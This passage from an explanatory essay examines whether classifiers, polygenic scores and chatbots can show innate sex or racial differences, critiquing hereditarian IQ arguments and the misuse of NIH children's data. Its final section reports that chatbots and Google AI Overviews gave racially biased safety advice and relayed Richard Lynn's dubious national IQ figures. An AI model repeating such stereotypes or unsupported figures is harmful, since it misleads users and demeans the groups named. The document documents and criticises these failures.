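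Their more serious complaint was that Ryali's team never analysed total brain volume, which differs substantially between the sexes and affects how brain regions connect. Samuel Morton had likewise left sex and stature out of his comparison of skulls. *Classifying sex with volume-matched brain MRI* reports that, in one German collection, classifying everyone with a head volume below 1,530 millilitres as female and everyone else as male was right 82.2% of the time. The match with Lockhart and colleagues' 82% is a coincidence, since the data differ, but a rule based on size alone, with no information about brain organisation, can evidently be that accurate.

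Liu, Mahony and colleagues (2026), in *Robust but independent sex differences in human brain function, structure, and behavior*, give the fullest test of how much remains after accounting for size. They studied 978 adults who had each done seven tasks in a scanner and many behavioural tests.

| What the classifier used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Volumes of brain regions | 86% |
| The same volumes after removing total grey matter | 65% |
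| Brain activity during the tasks | 88% |
| Behaviour | 91% |
| Behaviour without grip strength | 76% |

When the classifier uses brain anatomy, brain size accounts for most of its advantage over guessing. With other methods, more of that advantage remains after accounting for size. *Accurate sex prediction of cisgender and transgender individuals without brain size bias* reports high accuracy after matching men and women on head volume. A 2021 review by Lise Eliot, one of Lockhart's co-authors, found almost no regional differences after accounting for size, but Williams, Peyre and colleagues dispute the review in *Sex differences in the brain*.

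Size is a less likely explanation for the differences in activity. Liu and colleagues found that these mostly did not correspond to the differences in volume, and that people whose brain volumes were more typical of their sex did not have more typical activity (correlations were below .07). *Sex differences in functional cortical organization reflect differences in network topology* (Serio, Hettwer and colleagues, 2024) likewise attributes functional differences to the arrangement of networks and not to the shape of the cortex. But Liu and colleagues chose which brain regions to use from the same people on whom they tested the classifier, which may have inflated the 88%. They could check for this in an outside dataset only for anatomy. The individual differences in activity were also modest, at 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations for groups of regions. Brain scans also have confounders, and Fairer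 Disputations mentions head movement and bodily rhythms such as breathing as possible cues.

Accuracy doesn't show what causes a difference here either. Behaviour gave the highest accuracy in Liu and colleagues' study, and one of the behaviours on which the sexes differed most was how often people smoked. Smoking rates among women and men have changed greatly within a century, far too quickly for inheritance to explain.

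The better evidence for a biological contribution is that males and females usually differ in their chromosomes and, from before birth, in their exposure to hormones that affect growth. These differences help make men's bodies and heads larger on average, so the head-volume rule almost certainly relies partly on something innate. Self-described race has no comparable mechanism.

The causes of sex differences in brain activity are less clear. *Generalizable sex differences in functional brain organization follow the cortical hierarchy* (Luo, Hettwer and colleagues, 2026) reports that males had stronger connections between brain networks and females had stronger connections within them. This pattern appeared in each of four datasets, which together covered 3,355 people aged 5 to 23. Because the participants were young, adult occupations are an unlikely explanation. But even a five-year-old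 has been treated as a girl or a boy for years, so hormones and upbringing both remain possible causes.

### Controlling for other causes

Researchers can control for a recorded confounder by matching people who are alike on it, for example by pairing each man with a woman whose head volume is within 10 millilitres of his. This removes most of the difference in head size, but the pairs contain unusually many small-headed men and large-headed women, so the result may not apply to everyone else.

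Stratifying means splitting the data by level of the confounder and comparing groups within each level, as with portable and fixed scans. Gichoya and colleagues stratified by body-mass index, and the AUC stayed between 0.92 and 0.99. Neither method fully removes the effect of a factor that researchers have measured badly. For example, two people in the same body-mass index band can have very different amounts of muscle.

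Researchers can prevent some of these problems through balanced acquisition, which means scanning everyone on the same machine, with the same settings and in an order unrelated to group. Burns and colleagues approximated this by selecting similar scans afterwards, and suggested a study that would balance scanning from the start. But no scanning protocol can balance people's earlier diets or illnesses.

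A negative control is a comparison that should find nothing if the proposed explanation is right. If anatomy explains a race model's success, a model trained only on the empty margins of the X-rays should fail. If it succeeds, something about the imaging must differ between the groups. Dawei Wang's test on dating photographs with the faces masked was a control of this kind, and the classifier still beat chance. If the X-ray model failed on the margins, the result would be less informative, because a scanner setting might affect only the part of the image that shows the body.

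In a natural experiment, an outside event changes one possible cause while leaving the others much as they were. If a hospital replaced all its portable machines in one weekend, patients in the weeks before and after should be similar, so a sudden change in the gap between groups would probably come from the machines. Boas similarly used migration to test whether surroundings affect head shape. To study sex differences, researchers can compare XY men with women who have complete androgen insensitivity. These women also have XY chromosomes, but their cells do not respond to male hormones, so the comparison varies hormone response while holding the chromosomes constant. But most of them grow up as girls, so upbringing varies too, and the condition is rare, so samples are small.

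Matching and stratifying cannot remove a cause that nobody recorded. Geneticists face the same difficulty with population stratification, in which ancestry is linked both to gene variants and to living conditions. Researchers can calculate how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to produce the whole result and judge whether that strength is plausible, but they cannot tell from this whether such a cause exists.

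Controlling for too much can be as misleading as controlling for too little. If group B has more portable scans because its members are sicker, comparing only patients with the same type of scan hides a real inequality in health. Head size raises a similar problem. Researchers often call it a confounder, but a large head does not make anyone male. The more likely diagram is

sex → growth → head size → brain connections

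Sex affects the brain partly through head size, so controlling for head size removes part of its effect. That control is appropriate for testing whether men's and women's brains differ apart from their size, but not for estimating the total effect of sex. Liu and colleagues' figures of 86% and 65% correspond to these two different questions about anatomy. Neither figure isolates what is innate, because childhood nutrition also affects size, and hormones may affect the differences that remain.

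## Can genetic prediction models show that a group difference is innate?

A model's output is most convincing as evidence of an innate difference when the model works from DNA. People inherit their DNA at conception, and how they live doesn't change what they inherited, whereas a photograph or an X-ray records a body after years of living. Geneticists have used DNA to establish an innate group difference in skin colour, where they can point to particular variants. A difference between two groups' average predictions is much weaker evidence for traits that depend on thousands of variants, such as height or test scores, because researchers estimate the model's weights from people's actual heights and test scores, which also depend on how those people lived.

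### How a polygenic score is built

A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. Most of these variants are places in the genome where people differ by a single DNA letter. Because people get one copy of each chromosome from each parent, a person can carry zero, one or two copies of a given version.

The weights come from a genome-wide association study. Researchers take one variant at a time and fit a line relating the trait to the number of copies, usually adjusting for age, sex and broad patterns of ancestry. The slope of the line, β (beta), is the average difference in the trait that goes with one extra copy. After repeating this for millions of variants, they choose some or all of them and calculate

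score = β₁ × copies₁ + β₂ × copies₂ + …

Suppose three variants have estimated effects on height of 0.3, 0.2 and –0.1 centimetres per copy. Someone with two copies of the first and one copy of each of the others gets a score of 0.6 + 0.2 – 0.1, or 0.7 centimetres.

These scores can predict a trait well, and much better than any face classifier predicts personality or politics. *Identification and analysis of individuals who deviate from their genetically-predicted phenotype* describes a height score made from 3,198 variants, with weights estimated from 1.2 million people in European-based studies. Among 158,951 other people of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a British collection of genetic and health data, the score explained about 32% of the variation in height, and people whose score was one standard deviation higher were 5.2 centimetres taller on average.

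### What heritability leaves open

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. It is usually defined as h² = V_A / V_P, where V_P is the variance of the trait and V_A is the part that comes from the summed effects of individual genetic variants. If height in a population has a variance of 50 square centimetres, and V_A is 40, the heritability is 80%. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* traces the term to the 1930s, when it described how readily traits such as milk yield would respond to selective breeding.

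A trait can depend heavily on genes and still have low heritability. *Genes, Heritability, 'Race', and Intelligence* gives the example of fingers. Genes guide the growth of five fingers on each hand, but much of the variation in how many fingers people have comes from accidents with power tools and other machines.

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin used a thought experiment about two plots of corn to show that heritability within groups does not reveal the cause of a difference between them. A farmer takes two handfuls from a bag of genetically varied seed, sows one in rich soil and the other in poor soil, and treats all the plants within each plot exactly alike. Within a plot, only genes can make one plant taller than another, so heritability is 100%. But if the plants average 200 centimetres in the rich plot and 150 in the poor one, the soil caused the whole difference, because both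 handfuls came from the same bag.

The difference between plots can also be entirely genetic when heritability within each plot is zero. This would happen if each plot held a different variety, the plants within each plot were genetically identical, and the soil was equally patchy in every plot.

The behaviour geneticist John DeFries thought Lewontin had picked extreme cases. DeFries derived a formula that links "between-group heritability" to heritability within groups, and several researchers have since cited it in arguments about race and IQ. Schraiber and Edge (2024), in *Heritability within groups is uninformative about differences among groups*, showed that the link is not informative. The formula also contains the share of genetic variation that lies between the groups, which nobody can estimate without controlling the environment. For two groups, between-group heritability is simply

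h²_B = δ_G² / (δ_G + δ_E)²

Here δ_G is the difference between the groups' average genetic contributions to the trait, and δ_E is the difference between their average environmental contributions. Heritability within the groups does not appear.

Even a correct value of h²_B would not show which group has the genetic advantage. Suppose that group A scores one point higher than group B. If genes cause the whole gap, δ_G is 1, δ_E is 0 and h²_B is 1. But h²_B is also 1 if δ_G is –1 and δ_E is 2, in which case B has the genetic advantage and A scores higher only because of a better environment.

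Plant breeders avoid the problem by growing both varieties in the same garden. Nobody can do this with human populations.

### How tiny errors add up to a gap

A polygenic score can reflect environmental differences as well as genetic ones, even though it is meant to estimate the genetic contribution directly. This can happen because ancestry is associated with living conditions, a link called population stratification.

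Suppose that northern Europeans grew taller than southerners only because they ate better. Any variant that happened to be more common in the north would then seem to raise height. Association studies adjust for ancestry, but the adjustment can leave small errors, and the average difference in score between two groups adds those errors together:

gap = 2 × the sum of β × (p₂ – p₁)

For each variant, p₁ and p₂ are its frequencies in the two groups, and the 2 is there because everyone has two copies. Take 1,000 variants that have no effect on height. Suppose a study wrongly finds that, for each one, the version more common in the north adds 0.01 standard deviations to height, and that the frequencies differ by 0.02 (51% against 49%, for example). Each variant then adds 2 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.0004 standard deviations, to the predicted difference between the groups, which is too little to notice.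 Together they add 0.4 standard deviations, which for British men would be a false difference of about 2.7 centimetres.

The errors add up only because they are aligned with geography. If each were equally likely to favour north or south, they would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be about 0.013. Studying more people reduces random errors but not those aligned with geography.

### The reversal over height in Europe

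From 2012, several teams reported that polygenic scores for height rose from southern to northern Europe more steeply than chance could explain. They concluded that natural selection had favoured tallness in the north. Most took the weights for their scores from GIANT, a consortium that had combined 79 studies.

Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019), in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, recalculated the scores with weights from other data.

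| Source of the weights | People | North–south trend in scores |
|---|---|---|
| GIANT | 253,000 | strong |
| European siblings, as first released | 35,000 | strong |
| European siblings, corrected | 35,000 | none |
| UK Biobank, British ancestry | 337,000 | none |
| UK Biobank, British ancestry, no adjustment for ancestry | 337,000 | none |
| UK Biobank siblings | 35,000 | none |

Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019) independently reached the same conclusion in *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*. With the new weights, even the order of the populations changed.

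The two large datasets, GIANT and UK Biobank, gave mostly consistent results about which variants affect height. But versions more common in Britain than in Tuscany tended to have larger estimated effects in GIANT. This pattern accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the disagreements between the datasets, yet it was enough to produce the trend. The trend was absent from the UK Biobank data even without any adjustment, so those data were more reliable mainly because the participants had more similar ancestry.

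The earlier researchers knew about stratification and had checked their result three times with other data. One team re-estimated the effects of 1,400 variants in 4,819 Americans with siblings in the study, and another used 6,307 Sardinians. But both took their list of variants from GIANT, so a bias in the list could carry over. The third check, which used about 17,500 pairs of siblings, should have been free of bias from stratification, but in November 2018 its investigators confirmed that a programming error had left that bias in the data they had released. Some of the people who worked on the paper by Sohail and colleagues had also contributed to the original findings, and they deserve credit for retesting those findings.

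The reversal removed the evidence that selection had a strong effect on height, but it does not prove that selection had no effect. When Sohail and colleagues used only the variants with the strongest statistical support, a weaker north–south difference remained. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, which compares siblings, also found some evidence of recent selection for tallness, although the correlation was only 0.012, about half the size of the one from ordinary association data. Height is also an unusually favourable case because it is easy to measure accurately and geneticists have studied it more than almost any other trait. There is less reason to trust a comparison of genetic scores for intelligence or education.

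### What siblings can and cannot show

Comparing full siblings is useful because each child inherits a random half of each parent's DNA. The genetic differences between siblings therefore don't reflect differences in where their ancestors lived. If the sibling with more copies of a variant tends to be taller, regional differences in diet cannot be the reason.

*What are we learning from the genes of siblings?* describes a study by Tan and colleagues that covers 34 traits, with up to about 100,000 families for some of them. Family studies are still smaller than the largest ordinary studies, so their estimates are noisier. They can also introduce a new bias, because the results effectively come only from families where a parent carries two different versions of a variant and can therefore pass on different versions to their children.

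Even an unbiased estimate of a genetic effect can depend on the environment. Schraiber and Edge give the example of colourism, or prejudice against darker skin. If teachers treat the darker of two siblings worse, a variant that affects skin colour will appear to affect schooling, and in one sense it does, but only because of the teachers' behaviour. Sibling studies also do not measure how the environments of two populations differ, so they cannot show what else contributes to a gap between them.

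### Using a score in a different population

The weights in a genetic prediction model may not work in a population other than the one it was trained on. *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk* (Kleman, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model's scores become less accurate as people become more genetically distant from the training population, and that the average score can shift even when the true genetic average does not.

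Genetic scores can lack measurement invariance, which means that the same score can mean different things in two populations. One reason is that association studies often detect a marker near the variant that affects a trait, rather than the variant itself. Suppose a variant affecting height is missing from the test, but 95% of Europeans who carry a nearby marker also carry the variant. The marker then predicts height well in Europe. In a population with a different history, only half of those with the marker may have the variant, but the score still gives the marker its full European weight. Studies also more easily detect variants that are common in the people they recruit, so they can miss variants that matter elsewhere.

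Some researchers adjust the scores so that their average and spread no longer vary with ancestry. Kleman and colleagues tested a standard version of this adjustment on a score for skin pigmentation, and it removed all the differences between continental groups, even though those differences are real and strongly genetic. Unadjusted scores, however, can show false differences, so neither kind of score is a safe way to find out whether two groups differ.

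Researchers know that the difference in skin colour is genetic because they can identify variants that have large effects and very different frequencies across populations. They do not have to rely on the sum of thousands of doubtful estimates. Kleman and colleagues list prostate cancer, end-stage kidney disease and the number of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, as other traits strongly influenced by a few such variants. Genetics can therefore demonstrate an innate contribution to a group difference, although in these cases that contribution gives no reason to rank anyone.

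### Genetic clusters and Lewontin's 85%

Computers can identify people's ancestry from DNA. A separate argument is that if populations form genetic clusters, they probably also differ genetically in ability or temperament.

In 1972 Lewontin examined 17 genes for blood groups and proteins in populations around the world. He found that about 85% of the variation lay within populations, 8% between populations of the same race, and 6% between races. He concluded that racial classification had virtually no genetic significance.

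The geneticist A. W. F. Edwards replied in 2003 that Lewontin had considered each gene separately and therefore missed the information in their combination. Suppose that 70% of population A and 30% of population B carry a certain version of a gene, and for simplicity that each person has one copy. Then 84% of the variation lies within the populations, and guessing someone's population from this gene is wrong 30% of the time. With 20 independent genes of this kind, the guess is wrong only about 3% of the time, because small differences add up, as they did in the dating photographs.

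Noah Rosenberg and colleagues had already done this with real data in 2002. They used a program called Structure to analyze 377 genetic markers in 1,056 people from 52 populations. The program had no information about where anyone came from, but the analysts had to choose the number of clusters. With two clusters, Africa and the Americas were at opposite ends. With five, the clusters roughly matched Africa, western Eurasia including South Asia, East Asia, Oceania and the Americas. With six, the extra cluster consisted mainly of the Kalash, a small population in northern Pakistan. The five clusters resemble a traditional list of races partly because the analysts set the number at five, much as nineteenth-century anthropologists decided how many racial types to compare. But the program could not have found those clusters if the frequencies of genetic variants had no geographical pattern.

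Lewontin and Edwards were both right about the numbers. In Rosenberg's data, 93 to 95% of the variation lay within populations, even more than Lewontin had found, and the program could still recover broad ancestry. *Diversity and its causes* defends Lewontin on the grounds that he was targeting the historical idea of races as sharply different types. The high share of variation within populations does contradict that idea, but Edwards was right that it does not make ancestry undetectable.

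Neither result shows whether populations differ in a trait. A program identifies ancestry by scoring each variant according to which population it is more common in, but to predict a trait it has to score each variant according to whether it raises or lowers the trait. Suppose all 20 genes in the example affect height equally, and the height-raising version is more common in population A for ten of them and in B for the other ten. The program can still identify a person's population about 97% of the time, but the two populations have exactly the same average genetic height. Similarly, when Kleman and colleagues simulated populations that had been separate for 1,000 generations, how far variant frequencies had diverged did not predict the difference in average genetic value.

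In *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023), a committee of the US National Academies advised geneticists not to use race as a proxy for genetic variation, to describe people by genetic similarity where that is what matters, and to measure relevant environmental factors directly. The last recommendation may be the most useful for explaining group differences. "Genetically similar to a West African reference sample" is more precise than "Black", but the people it describes may still face the same discrimination.

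The Behavior Genetics Association's *BGA Statement Against the Misuse of Behavioral Genetics Research* (2025) condemns the use of the field's results to support mistaken claims about behavioural differences between socially defined groups. It correctly points out that racial and ethnic labels do not accurately reflect genetic differences. The labels do correlate with ancestry, though, and a good reply to the claims has to work even when researchers measure ancestry precisely.

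### The hereditarian argument about test scores

Hereditarians in this debate believe that genes explain a substantial part of the difference in average test scores between racial groups. In 1969 the educational psychologist Arthur Jensen called it "a not unreasonable hypothesis that genetic factors are strongly implicated" in the gap between Black and white Americans (quoted in Dissent's *Race and IQ*). He argued that IQ was highly heritable and that compensatory education had failed to close the gap. Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray made a similar argument in *The Bell Curve* (1994), which put the heritability of IQ among white people at 60%.

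*Genetic and environmental contributions to population group differences*, a hereditarian paper from 2007, estimates heritability in white populations at 50 to 80%. It reports similar values for Black Americans and East Asians, based on less evidence, and examines whether the same mixture of causes explains differences between groups.

Hereditarians also argue that the environmental gap would have to be implausibly large. If heritability is 75%, the environment accounts for 25% of the variance in test scores, so environmental influences have a standard deviation half that of the scores. For the environment alone to produce a gap of one standard deviation in scores, the two groups' average environments would have to differ by two environmental standard deviations. The average member of the lower-scoring group would then have a worse environment than about 98% of the other group.

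This argument is better than pointing to heritability, but it assumes that environments differ between groups in the same ways as they do within them. In Lewontin's corn plots, the environment did not vary within either plot, yet the difference in soil between them caused a gap of 50 centimetres. Studies within each group could similarly miss discrimination that affects nearly everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Average environments can also change a great deal. James Flynn, a political scientist, documented rises of roughly three IQ points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, or about a standard deviation in fifty years, which is too fast for genetic change to explain. These gains show that high heritability does not rule out a large environmental cause, though they do not show what caused the racial gap.

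The failure of compensatory education is also weak evidence of an innate difference, because a programme that lasts a few years may not change the conditions that matter. Block (1995) concluded in *How heritability misleads about race* that heritability is an uninteresting measure that only misleads people about race.

The 2007 paper tried a more direct test. It used twins to estimate the heritability of individual puzzles in a reasoning test, and compared these estimates with the size of the group differences on the same puzzles. A positive correlation would not be enough to show that the group differences had a genetic cause, because some puzzles measure reasoning better than others, with less guesswork. Those puzzles would tend to show both higher heritability and a larger group gap, even if poor schooling had caused the entire gap.

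In *When heritability within groups is informative about differences among groups*, Fuerst and Warne reply that Schraiber and Edge's title is misleading. The journal declined to publish their comment because its editors thought it added little to the discussion. The objection has some basis, because heritability can become informative when combined with a model of evolution. If populations drift apart by chance, the expected squared distance of a population's genetic average from the overall average is 2 × V_A × F_ST, where V_A is the trait's additive genetic variance and F_ST is the share of genetic variation that lies between populations. With V_A at half the trait's variance and F_ST at 0.1, a typical distance is √0.1, or about 0.3 standard deviations. A more heritable trait is expected to drift further.

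However, chance is equally likely to raise or lower a population's genetic average, so this calculation cannot show which of two groups has the higher one. Natural selection can also keep populations' averages similar or make them diverge. Schraiber and Edge accept that evolutionary models may help estimate how large a genetic difference is likely to be, but point out that its direction remains unknown without a clear understanding of the groups' environments.

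The same reply applies to a popular version of the argument. In *Richard Hanania on Race and Intelligence*, the psychologist Turkheimer (2026) quotes the writer Richard Hanania's view that it is ridiculous to doubt that populations differ in some important mental traits, and calls it scientifically empty. Hanania may well be right that some average difference exists, since exact equality in every trait would be a remarkable coincidence. But we can't infer from this which trait differs, by how much or in whose favour.

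Some hereditarians look for evidence in people of mixed ancestry. In 2019 Jordan Lasker, Bryan Pesta, John Fuerst and Emil Kirkegaard reported that those with more European ancestry had higher test scores, and argued that genes were probably the reason. Schraiber and Edge show that if genetic and environmental influences both change steadily with ancestry, the slope of such a relationship is the sum of the two effects (δ_G + δ_E), so it cannot separate them. McIntire (2026), in *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'*, notes that the 2019 paper measured families' socioeconomic status only by the parents' education. This leaves out factors such as income, neighbourhood and discrimination.

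Health records suggest that these correlations can be misleading. Kleman and colleagues cite a study of African Americans in which 30 diseases were significantly related to genetic ancestry. For 28 of them, people genetically more similar to African populations had a higher risk. There is little evidence that Africans carry more harmful variants, so genes are unlikely to be responsible in nearly every case. Poverty, racism and poor access to health care would explain such a consistent pattern more easily.

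Provine (1986) quotes a 1976 resolution by the Genetics Society of America stating that there was no convincing evidence for or against an appreciable genetic difference in intelligence between races. The methods have improved enormously since then, but none of the evidence described here settles the question. In *Charles Murray Replies About Our Bet*, Turkheimer (2026) quotes Murray's prediction that most of the genetic picture of IQ would be filled in by 2025, and claims to have won their bet about it.

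### Selection over ten thousand years

The most important recent evidence comes from ancient DNA. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East. It tested whether genetic variants had become steadily more or less common, after allowing for migration and mixture between populations. The polygenic score that predicts intelligence-test results today rose by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years, and the score for years of schooling rose by 0.63.

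Akbari and colleagues controlled for stratification much better than the early height studies did. The height score showed an extremely strong trend that disappeared once they applied their correction. The rise in the schooling score also appeared when they used weights from East Asian studies, which should not share biases from European population structure. Weights from family studies gave weaker support. Selection therefore probably acted on some of these variants.

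But the study compares West Eurasians with their own ancestors, so it does not show that Europeans have a genetic advantage over anyone else. Piffer (2025), in *Directional Selection and Evolution of Polygenic Traits in Eastern Eurasia*, also reports selection for higher IQ and education scores, using 1,245 ancient genomes from that region. If this smaller study is right, the trend was not limited to Europe. Similar trends still could not show which population is ahead now, because nobody knows how their genetic averages compared at the start.

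It is also unclear what selection favoured. Nobody took intelligence tests or attended school for most of this period, and most of the change happened more than two thousand years ago. Many of the variants that predict higher test scores today also predict a lower risk of diabetes-related traits, so selection may have acted on metabolism. Akbari and colleagues found no trend in the score for brain volume, the trait that Morton tried to measure with seed and shot. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) reports that advocates of race science now cite ancient DNA and polygenic scores, and argues that the evidence contradicts their claims.

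### Getting hold of restricted data

Fuerst and Pesta, who worked on the 2019 paper, obtained the data for it under false pretences. According to McIntire's investigation for The New York Times, Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University, asked the US National Institutes of Health in 2018 for data on about 9,500 children in Philadelphia, saying he was studying sex differences. Fuerst had told him in an email that this would be "a sneaky way" to study race and intelligence as well. Pesta told McIntire that he had not misled the agency and that his research was sound.

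While the NIH was still investigating his use of the Philadelphia data, it gave him access to the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, which has scans and DNA from more than 11,000 children. In 2021 the NIH suspended his access to its collections for three years, and his university dismissed him the following year. His collaborators have continued to publish from the data. McIntire counts at least 16 papers that draw on the two studies and claim to find biological evidence of racial differences in intelligence. One analysis by Fuerst ranked ethnic groups by IQ, although it included only 24 Vietnamese children and 17 Pacific Islanders.

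The ABCD Study has condemned the misuse and says nobody obtained the children's names or addresses. The argument about ancestry and environment would fail even with properly obtained data, so the deception alone does not make the papers' conclusions wrong. But some families told McIntire they would never have taken part if they had known how researchers would use the information. Chatbots, including ChatGPT and Grok, have since cited some of the papers in answers about race and intelligence.

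## What does a chatbot's statement about a group show?

When ChatGPT and Grok cited papers based on the misused children's data, they repeated what other people had written and added no evidence of their own. A chatbot works from text, whereas a face classifier or a genetic score at least uses photographs or DNA of the people it describes. Because a chatbot's answers are fluent and often precise, readers can easily mistake them for findings about people.

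### How a language model comes to describe a group

A chatbot runs on a language model, which learns to predict text. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and in training the word that actually came next serves as the label. Over trillions of words, it learns grammar, many facts, and the descriptions that people usually attach to different groups. Its examples come from census reports, novels, jokes and abuse, and nothing in the training procedure marks which are accurate.

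Even a model that learned its training texts perfectly could give a false picture of people. Suppose that groups A and B each have 100,000 members, and that members of each group commit 100 assaults a year. Newspapers mention the attacker's nationality in 60 of group A's cases but only 5 of group B's. The articles then connect A with assault twelve times as often as B, although the rates are equal. A model that reproduced this ratio would match the newspapers but overstate A's assault rate relative to B's.

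The developer then tunes the model. People or other models compare possible answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Tuning teaches a chatbot to answer a question instead of continuing it, and to refuse some requests or add disclaimers.

Many products also search the web. Tech Policy Press' *AI-Powered Web Search Gives Climate Deniers and Conspiracy Theorists Free Rein* explains the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program finds pages, selects the most relevant and summarises them. Google told The Conversation that AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, are meant to "match content from the web to the words in your query". The wording of a question therefore affects the answer both by determining which pages the program retrieves and by supplying the text that the model continues. Chatbots also often choose partly at random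 among likely words, so the same question can get different answers.

### Report, relay or measurement

Suppose a chatbot says that people from a certain country are unfriendly. A reader could take this as a report of what people have written about the country, a claim repeated from one page the chatbot retrieved, such as a travel blog, or a measurement of how friendly the country's people are.

Readers can usually reasonably treat such an answer as a rough report, because tuning and the wording of the question affect which associations appear. If the program retrieved a page, the answer may relay what that page says, and the reader can open it to check. But the answer can't be a measurement, because the chatbot did not observe, test or question anyone in the country.

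Texts contain a great deal of information about people, and a chatbot that summarizes them well can report well-documented facts, such as a country's average height, but only because someone measured heights and published the results. The evidence is the survey, and a chatbot repeating it makes it no stronger or weaker. Researchers have also tried using language models in place of survey respondents, and found that the answers varied too little and that their bias changed unpredictably from topic to topic.

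### Alone with a Briton or an Algerian

In August 2026 a Reddit user noticed that Google's AI Overviews gave alarming advice to users who typed that they were alone with a member of certain groups. *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026) confirmed this. For "I'm alone with an African", the summary told users who felt unsafe to lock the door and call emergency services. It added that being alone with someone is a concern only if one feels threatened, and then repeated the advice. *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the same query about a Briton produced a suggestion to make a cup of tea.

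Other people found similar contrasts. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, Mitra (2026) reproduced a hostile answer for "muslim" but not for "christian" or "hindu". Outlook India's *'Call The Police'* (2026) describes a test by the broadcaster DW in which queries about Indian, Colombian and South African men prompted warnings but queries about German and British men did not. The French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video in which the summary recommended enjoying an Italian's charm but gave police numbers for an Algerian. There were exceptions, such as the summary for a Haitian, which noted that nationality makes no difference to being with another person.

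Google replied on August 20 that the results were not what they should be and that the word "alone" had set off a safety flag (Drecksler, 2026, *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews*). The flag may be why the summaries mentioned emergencies at all. But every query contained "alone", so that word cannot explain why the summaries mentioned tea for Britons and the police for Algerians. The name of the group must have mattered too, and not only for nationalities. After the nationality queries began to return neutral results, a query about someone from Virginia Beach still produced a warning.

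By August 26, the original prompts produced only generic replies or requests for more context. Algerians were no more or less safe to be around than they had been three days earlier, so the answers had changed for reasons unrelated to them.

Writing for the French technology site Next, Saliou (2026) extended the test to the chatbots Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans*. To varying degrees, all three were more favourable to the Western nationalities in the test and less favourable to several African ones. All three presented Roma as dangerous. The wording mattered here too, because only Gemini responded to the bare statement, and the other two needed a direct question. Saliou attributes the result about Roma to the prevalence of prejudice against them, which is the most likely explanation, although the test did not trace the answers to particular texts. The test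 does show that tuning at three companies had failed to remove the stereotype.

### Richard Lynn's national IQ figures

In July 2026, users complained that AI Overviews gave different answers when asked whether it was acceptable to want only a white doctor and whether it was acceptable to want only a Black one. Google replied that the answer seemed to be "picking up particular web pages" and that Gemini on its own did not give it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026). If so, AI Overviews was repeating content from those pages.

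A relayed answer looks more like a measurement when it contains a number. WIRED's *Google, Microsoft, and Perplexity Are Promoting Scientific Racism in Search Results* (2024) reports that Patrik Hermansson, a researcher at the British anti-racism group Hope Not Hate, searched Google for the IQs of different nations. AI Overviews gave 80 for Pakistan, 75.2 for Kenya and 45.07 for Sierra Leone. The figures came from a dataset by Richard Lynn, who spent two decades as president of the Pioneer Fund, a foundation that financed research on race and intelligence. WIRED found that Microsoft's Copilot and the search engine Perplexity also drew on Lynn's work. Copilot gave 91 for Sierra Leone, citing a site called Brainstats.

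The figure of 45.07 is implausible even before one looks at the sample. Test designers scale IQ tests to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 in a reference population. About 1 in 8,000 people in that population would score below 45, and most of them would need help with everyday life. Sierra Leone has millions of people who farm, trade and bring up children, so a test that gave them this average would not be measuring their intelligence. Copilot's figure for the same country was 46 points higher, or about three standard deviations.

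Many of Lynn's samples were tiny or unrepresentative. The geneticist Adam Rutherford points out that the Somali figure came from one group of young refugees in a Kenyan camp, and the figure for Botswana from 104 Tswana-speaking school students who took the test in English. The demographer Rebecca Sear notes that Angola's figure rests on 19 people. Refugee children have often missed years of school, and a test in a second language partly measures knowledge of that language. Neither sample can represent a country, and averaging more samples of the same kind would not correct the problem.

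Even a representative sample would describe people's schooling and health at one time, not a fixed quality of the nation. *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’*, an opinion article by David Robert Grimes in Scientific American, cites a 26.3-point rise in IQ in Kenya between 1984 and 1998. Grimes calls this the national IQ, but the underlying study compared young schoolchildren in a single rural district. Still, their scores rose by more than the 24.8-point gap between 75.2 and 100.

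Google told WIRED that for some queries "there may not be a lot of high quality web content available". This is a fair description of the problem, but AI Overviews could have left out the number instead of giving one to two decimal places. The software is not solely to blame. Rutherford told WIRED that academics had cited Lynn's databases hundreds of times with little questioning, so a program that looks for authoritative sources would find plenty of apparent support for them.

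Search tools do not always pass on bad material. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that AI summaries on search pages left false narratives unchallenged more often than ordinary search results did, while chatbots did so less often. But a BBC investigation, described in Ticong's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* (2026), found that misleading web pages could influence both AI Overviews and chatbots.

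### Stereotypes about invented people

A chatbot can reproduce a stereotype without stating it. *From Myth to Model* (Gutman and Gilead, 2026), a study in American Psychologist, looked for hidden associations with Jews. Jeffay (2026) reports in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* that the researchers had ChatGPT produce 126 typically Jewish names and 126 non-Jewish ones. The Jerusalem Post adds that the names were for American men and women aged 18 to 80. For each name, the model invented a home, a job, values, and good and bad traits, then wrote a biography of about 100 words. The researchers removed the names and all mention of religion, then asked a model to rate the characters.

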